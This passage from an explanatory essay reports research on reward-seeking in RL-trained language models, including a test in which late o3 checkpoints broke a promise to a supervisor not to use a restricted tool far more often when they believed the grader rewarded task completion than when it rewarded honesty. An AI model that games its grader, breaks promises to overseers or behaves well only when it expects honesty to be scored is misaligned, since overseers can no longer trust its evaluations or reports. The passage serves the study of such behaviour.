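(how often the model uses f when only the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses f when only users prefer it).

A positive result means that the model follows the grader over the other authority. The test needs both authorities because an earlier test with only one failed. There, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and adopted that style because it inferred that the leadership would approve. A model whose only goal was to help users could likewise treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users prefer.

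Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in a run that trained only capabilities, without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed much less. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

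| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version would therefore have looked very honest to a developer who tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

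To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They report a second check in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's website. When Redwood Research trained the same open model to hack its rewards, the model's tendency to side with the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model, which had picked up hacking less strongly, changed much less.

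The results apply only to the kinds of task in the tests, and something else about the documents might have favoured the grader. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce a measurable effect, but it does not refute the findings for o3, which is a different model with different training.

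One explanation for the difference could be how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that works in one kind of task is reinforced only by training on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind.

Suppose each narrow habit is at first 100 times as common as reward-seeking, and each successful round of training makes a strategy 1.1 times as common as before. After 100 rounds on a single task, the habit for that task and reward-seeking have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 100 times as common. If the 100 rounds are instead divided equally among ten tasks, each habit grows only during the ten rounds on its own task, while reward-seeking grows in all 100. Reward-seeking ends up about 53 times as common as any one habit.

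In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits changes in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures behind them, so that researchers can use measurements to test arguments about those pressures. They tested the framework on language models with several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

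This prediction complicates the usual advice to train on more varied tasks. Variety helps against a narrow shortcut because the shortcut fails on some tasks. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly anticipates its grader can earn a high reward on all of them, so training doesn't push it to change.

### What an announcement changes

The comparison with machine learning is limited because people can respond to a new rule once it is announced, before it is applied. Applicants may start studying, or give up, on the day a college publishes its new weights, and creators may plan different videos. An unused expert has no motives and changes only through updates, so it stays exactly as it was until the router sends it a token. The same is true of method B in the mathematics example and of the rejected instructions in Hu and Tang's loops.

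The remedies differ for the same reason. A threshold lottery works by changing what candidates expect, but an expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so a chance of more tokens has no effect unless they arrive. A developer can therefore make an expert learn by sending it tokens at random, although a college can't use random admissions to make its applicants study.

The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when Højmark and colleagues told it what the grader rewarded, even though they did not reward it for acting on the information. It reacted much like an applicant who reads an announcement of a new formula, except that it learned the information through further training on documents.

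The resemblance is limited to the direction of a response, which the weights in a formula control, and does not extend to discouragement or complacency. The models in these experiments chose between two styles of code, or between keeping and breaking a promise. They did not compete with other models for a limited number of places, and the experiments did not vary how likely a reward was. Evidence that a model follows its grader's preferences therefore does not show that it would try less hard when success looked unattainable.
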